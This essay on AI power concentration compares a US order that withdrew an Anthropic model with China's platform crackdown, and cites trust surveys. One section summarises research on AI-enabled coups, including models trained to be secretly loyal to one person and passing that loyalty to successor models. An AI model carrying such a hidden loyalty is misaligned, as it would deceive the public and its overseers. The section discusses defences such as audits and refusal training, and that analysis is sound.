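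Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the shutdown by comparing users who lost the model with similar users who kept it. Few customers could have come to depend on it in three days. On this evidence, the shutdown had little immediate effect on the total use of Chinese models. It may increase their use over time if foreign companies now choose models that Washington cannot withdraw.

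Token counts also exaggerate how much power has shifted. Anthropic had about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Among customers of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, the share of AI buyers paying for platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. Nolan reports that Anthropic's share also rose, to 43.5 per cent, in the month after the shutdown.

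### The danger of putting AI in the state's hands

Government control can concentrate power further even if it breaks a company's dominance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most developed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a small group would no longer need their consent. The three researchers describe several ways this could happen:

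- A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside a developer could train models that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to one person. Those models might pass the loyalty on to later ones they help to build.
- A few people could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning or designing weapons.

A national project that merged the leading laboratories would make sole access to the most capable models more likely, since nobody outside the project would have a comparable one. A government that forced developers to drop their limits on military use would also remove one of the remaining opportunities for someone to refuse such use.

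But the argument also supports some state intervention, because company executives could use the same methods, and a public body that inspects models for hidden loyalties would make a coup harder. The researchers want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to audit those models, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. Their scenarios depend on AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on. Today's systems cannot do this, so the argument cannot be tested against past coups.

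### The danger of leaving it with the companies

Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, worries more about unaccountable firms. She argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that the few companies with the resources to build AI have more economic power than many nations and use it to fend off policies that would hurt their business. Abiri (2025) adds in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that fear of losing a race with China gives companies a patriotic excuse to escape oversight.

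*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it called for regulators to be able to see what developers were doing. The record since then supports that conclusion, as companies could show that they had kept only about half of their voluntary commitments.

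Abiri also claims that good regulation attracts investment, and praises clear rules because they reduce uncertainty. This is consistent with the Chinese start-up study, in which Rong and colleagues blame the fall in investment on uncertainty about what regulators would do next. Alibaba's shares rose when the penalty became known. A published rule can restrain a company with less harm to its smaller competitors than a sudden campaign.

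People who fear the state and people who fear the companies disagree most about who should be able to veto a model's release, but they have much less reason to disagree about disclosure. Requiring companies to report accidents and open their models to independent auditors limits their secrecy without letting officials decide what they may release. Disclosure is therefore the safest first step for anyone unsure which danger is greater. However, it does not stop a dangerous model, and a government that waits for certainty before giving anyone the power to stop one may act too late.

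### Whom the public trusts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. In the survey, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The difference is small and the two questions describe different tasks, so the answers do not show that Americans trust companies more than the government.

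Pew asked 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Of the experts, 53 per cent had little or no confidence in the government and 55 per cent had little or none in the companies.

In the same survey, 58 per cent of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. Many Americans apparently want the government to regulate AI but do not expect it to do it well.

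In early 2025 Pew asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Pew did not survey people in China, where criticising the government can be risky and answers would be hard to interpret. The survey predates the Fable 5 order, and Pew did not ask who should be able to stop a model.

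### Two interventions compared

The Chinese campaign concerned internet platforms, so its column in the table counts competing platforms and treats a share sale or acquisition as equivalent to a model release.

| | US export-control letter, June 2026 | Chinese platform campaign, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent companies | No developer entered or left because of it | The largest firms lost part of their market value; fewer start-ups entered than in other industries |
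| Veto | Before: Anthropic. After: also the Commerce Department, in practice | Before: mostly the company. After: regulators far more often, for instance over share sales abroad |
| Refusal | Before: refusing the Pentagon's terms had cost Anthropic its military work. After: refusing a request can also take a model off the market within hours | Before: Jack Ma could criticise regulators in public. After: no large platform is known to have openly refused |
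| Information | Officials published neither the letter nor their evidence | SAMR published its reasons for fining Alibaba; the leadership's reasons for the timing stayed secret |

The American letter transferred power to officials but did not reduce it. No customer or competitor gained a right against Anthropic, and the National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The formal controls lasted 18 days, but weeks later Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions. The letter also affects other developers because it showed that the department could impose such controls.

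The Chinese campaign reduced the platforms' power but increased the government's. Merchants who had been forced to sell only on Alibaba could open shops elsewhere, so Alibaba lost power and many small businesses gained some. Officials also gained power over every platform, while no court or legislature gained any over the officials. A merchant and a platform's founder could therefore honestly disagree about whether the campaign reduced concentrated power.

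### What nobody can measure yet

The most important effects of an intervention may leave no trace. A developer that drops a model because it expects officials to object will rarely announce it. If an intervention deters people from founding start-ups, the yearly count of new start-ups can reveal the drop, but there are too few leading AI developers for such statistics.

Outsiders also cannot count vetoes made in private. There is no public record of how many models, if any, the US National Security Agency has rejected, and in China, instructions given by telephone leave even less evidence. Without such figures, an analyst cannot tell whether a government seldom objects because it is permissive or because companies already do what it wants.

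The use of open models can also be measured only in part. OpenRouter's data cover the requests that pass through it, but not those that a hospital or ministry sends to a copy of a model on its own computers. Organisations that fear interference by a foreign government have the best reason to run their own copies, so the available figures may leave out the users whom the June shutdown alarmed most.
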